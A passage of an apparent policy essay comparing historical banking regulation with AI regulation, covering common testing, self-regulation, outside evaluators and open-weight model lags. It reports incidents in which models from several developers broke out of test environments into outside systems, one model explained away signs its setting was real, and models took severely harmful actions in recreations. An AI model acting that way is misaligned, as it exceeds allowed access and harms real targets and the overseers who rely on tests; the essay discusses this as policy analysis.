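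It also makes the banks look less harmful than they were. Noteholder losses leave out the wages and trade that stopped when most of Illinois's money disappeared, and most of the harm from a panic fell on people who held no bad notes. Banking therefore met this condition only in part. Still, its losses were mostly in money, and creditors could recover some of them later, whereas a death or the theft of a file can't be undone.

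### One weakness in every model

Illinois's banks failed together because so many of them held southern bonds. The nearest equivalent in AI may be that developers train models in similar ways. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all entered outside systems, which suggests a shared cause. The leading candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. It can reward a model for finishing a task by any available means. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing this kind of training to work on safety.

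The evidence for a common cause is still thin. Anthropic looked for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning, its habit of explaining away signs that its surroundings were real. The company found no single root cause, and the habit did not become more common during reinforcement learning. All four of Anthropic's incidents also involved the same kind of setup error by one partner, so the tests themselves were a shared weakness. Chips are a less convincing candidate, because a shortage of the Nvidia chips many developers rely on would slow their work more than it would make their models dangerous.

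A compulsory test could create a shared weakness, as the bond rule did. If every developer must pass the same test, they will all prepare for it, and a flaw it misses could appear in every model.

The arithmetic differs from that in banking, however. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous flaw, and any given test misses it one time in ten.

| Testing arrangement | Chance that all five flawed models pass | Chance that at least one passes |
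|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own test | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| All use one common test | 10% | 10% |
| All use the common test and their own | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% |

The figures assume that separate tests make their mistakes independently. For banks, the first column of results matters most because customers can move to the banks that survive, so separate tests are much safer than a common one. If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the last column matters more, and five separate tests give the flaw five chances to go undetected.

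Requiring a common test and letting developers add their own provides a shared standard while keeping some variety in testing. The bond rules left little room for such additions, because bank owners who had put most of their funds into the required bonds had little left to hold anything safer. An AI testing rule would repeat this mistake if the required test became the only one companies ran.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

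Scotland's established banks lobbied for the Act of 1765, which made it harder for small rivals to issue notes. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* identifies the same danger in Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony calling for AI regulation. It describes an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers," an economist's phrase for a law's sincere supporters and those who profit from it, as smugglers did from bans on alcohol.

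Existing AI rules only partly support this suspicion. New York's law exempts smaller companies, so it burdens the leaders but not newcomers. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill said it was too weak, not that it shut out competitors. Industry influence could lead to lenient rules for everyone as easily as to barriers to entry, and a regulator needs some protection against both.

Self-regulation would be harder for AI developers than it was for Indiana's banks. Those banks watched each other because each was liable for the others' debts and their board could close a bad member. The six companies in the White House accord share no losses. If five developers guaranteed one another and one caused $10 billion of damage that it could not pay for, the other four would each owe $2.5 billion. Facing that risk, each developer would want to inspect its rivals closely, but inspection would show how those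 rivals build their models, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. Goodspeed also found that mutual insurance made banks more likely to fail, which is another reason for caution.

Expulsion would also harm an AI company less than it would harm a bank. Philadelphia's banks could ruin the Bank of Penn Township in a day by refusing its notes, because notes that other banks reject are of little use as money. An AI developer doesn't need its rivals to accept its model, but it does need computing power, so a club that included data center owners might be able to make a serious threat.

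Outside evaluators might replace inspection by rivals, but how well they do so depends on their authority. Gyges (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter, whereas METR entered by agreement, and its contract to investigate the four incidents ran for eight weeks, with an extension if both sides wanted one. Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement worthless, since METR has published disagreements with the company, but METR can only disagree and cannot halt a release.

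A government regulator would have that power, and its mistakes would affect every company. If the St. Louis Fed's policy had covered all of Mississippi during the Depression, the whole state would have suffered, and nobody would have known that Atlanta's more generous lending worked better. State AI laws preserve some of that variety, but a failed experiment with AI in one state may also harm others.

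### Models that cross borders

Ohio banned small notes from other states because its own rules could not keep them out. Licensing in one country would leave the same gap for open-weight models from abroad, many of which are Chinese. The size of that gap depends on how far those models trail closed ones, a lag that several groups have measured.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight models*, by the AI progress research group Epoch AI, both compare models on hacking skills. Epoch AI also compares general ability using an index that combines many benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

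| Estimate | Period | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 |

These estimates suggest that if a regulator had blocked a dangerous ability on January 1, a downloadable model with the same ability would have appeared between April and August. The delay might be somewhat longer if open-weight developers learn from the closed models that others release, because a domestic block would then slow foreign developers too.

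Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that limits on access to the strongest hacking models no longer serve their purpose. He cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which expect attackers to have these abilities and want organizations to prepare.

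Uren is right that limits cannot keep an ability away from attackers for long, but a delay of a few months can still help defenders a lot. Software companies could use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent. They would need to work quickly, because Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

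### The case for open entry and the case for permission

Defenders of open entry can point out that official rules helped cause many banking disasters. Bond requirements left Illinois's banks exposed to losses on southern bonds, and the six-partner rule kept English banks small. The national banks had federal licenses and still suffered panics for 50 years. A license for AI would depend on tests before release, but Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the behavior seen in 2026, and the tests themselves caused the damage.

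Anthropic also began correcting the problem without a licensing authority. It looked for incidents, published what it found and changed its testing. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30 percent. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do to a real target. The figures still show fast improvement.

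Supporters of licensing can accept all of this and reply that AI lacks most of the restraints that worked on banks. There is no weekly exchange that sends bad models back to their makers, and a developer's losses are limited to its own assets. The Ayr Bank lasted almost three years even though it redeemed its notes on demand and its partners owned vast estates. A model that fails 30 percent of safety tests may be better than its predecessor and still too dangerous to release.

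They can also point to the cautious banker in Vera Smith's account, who expects a slump but joins the boom for fear of missing the profits. Anthropic says it supports coordinated, verifiable pacing of frontier development because safety research needs to move faster than capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some training on their own, which counts against the idea that competition makes caution impossible. But each had just suffered public embarrassment, and neither could be sure the others would slow down too.

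The incidents also suggest a rule that officials could enforce without using discretion or judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A law could require every developer to cut its test environments off from the internet, just as free banking laws required every bank to redeem its notes.

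A rule like that addresses a failure people have already seen, but the larger risks are ones that tests may miss. With open-weight models, the timing of a rule also matters as much as its content. Illinois corrected its bond rule in 1857, four years before the collapse, but exempted banks that had already deposited their bonds. A law passed after a dangerous open-weight model appears would leave a similar gap, even if Congress wrote no exemption, because it could not recall the existing copies.
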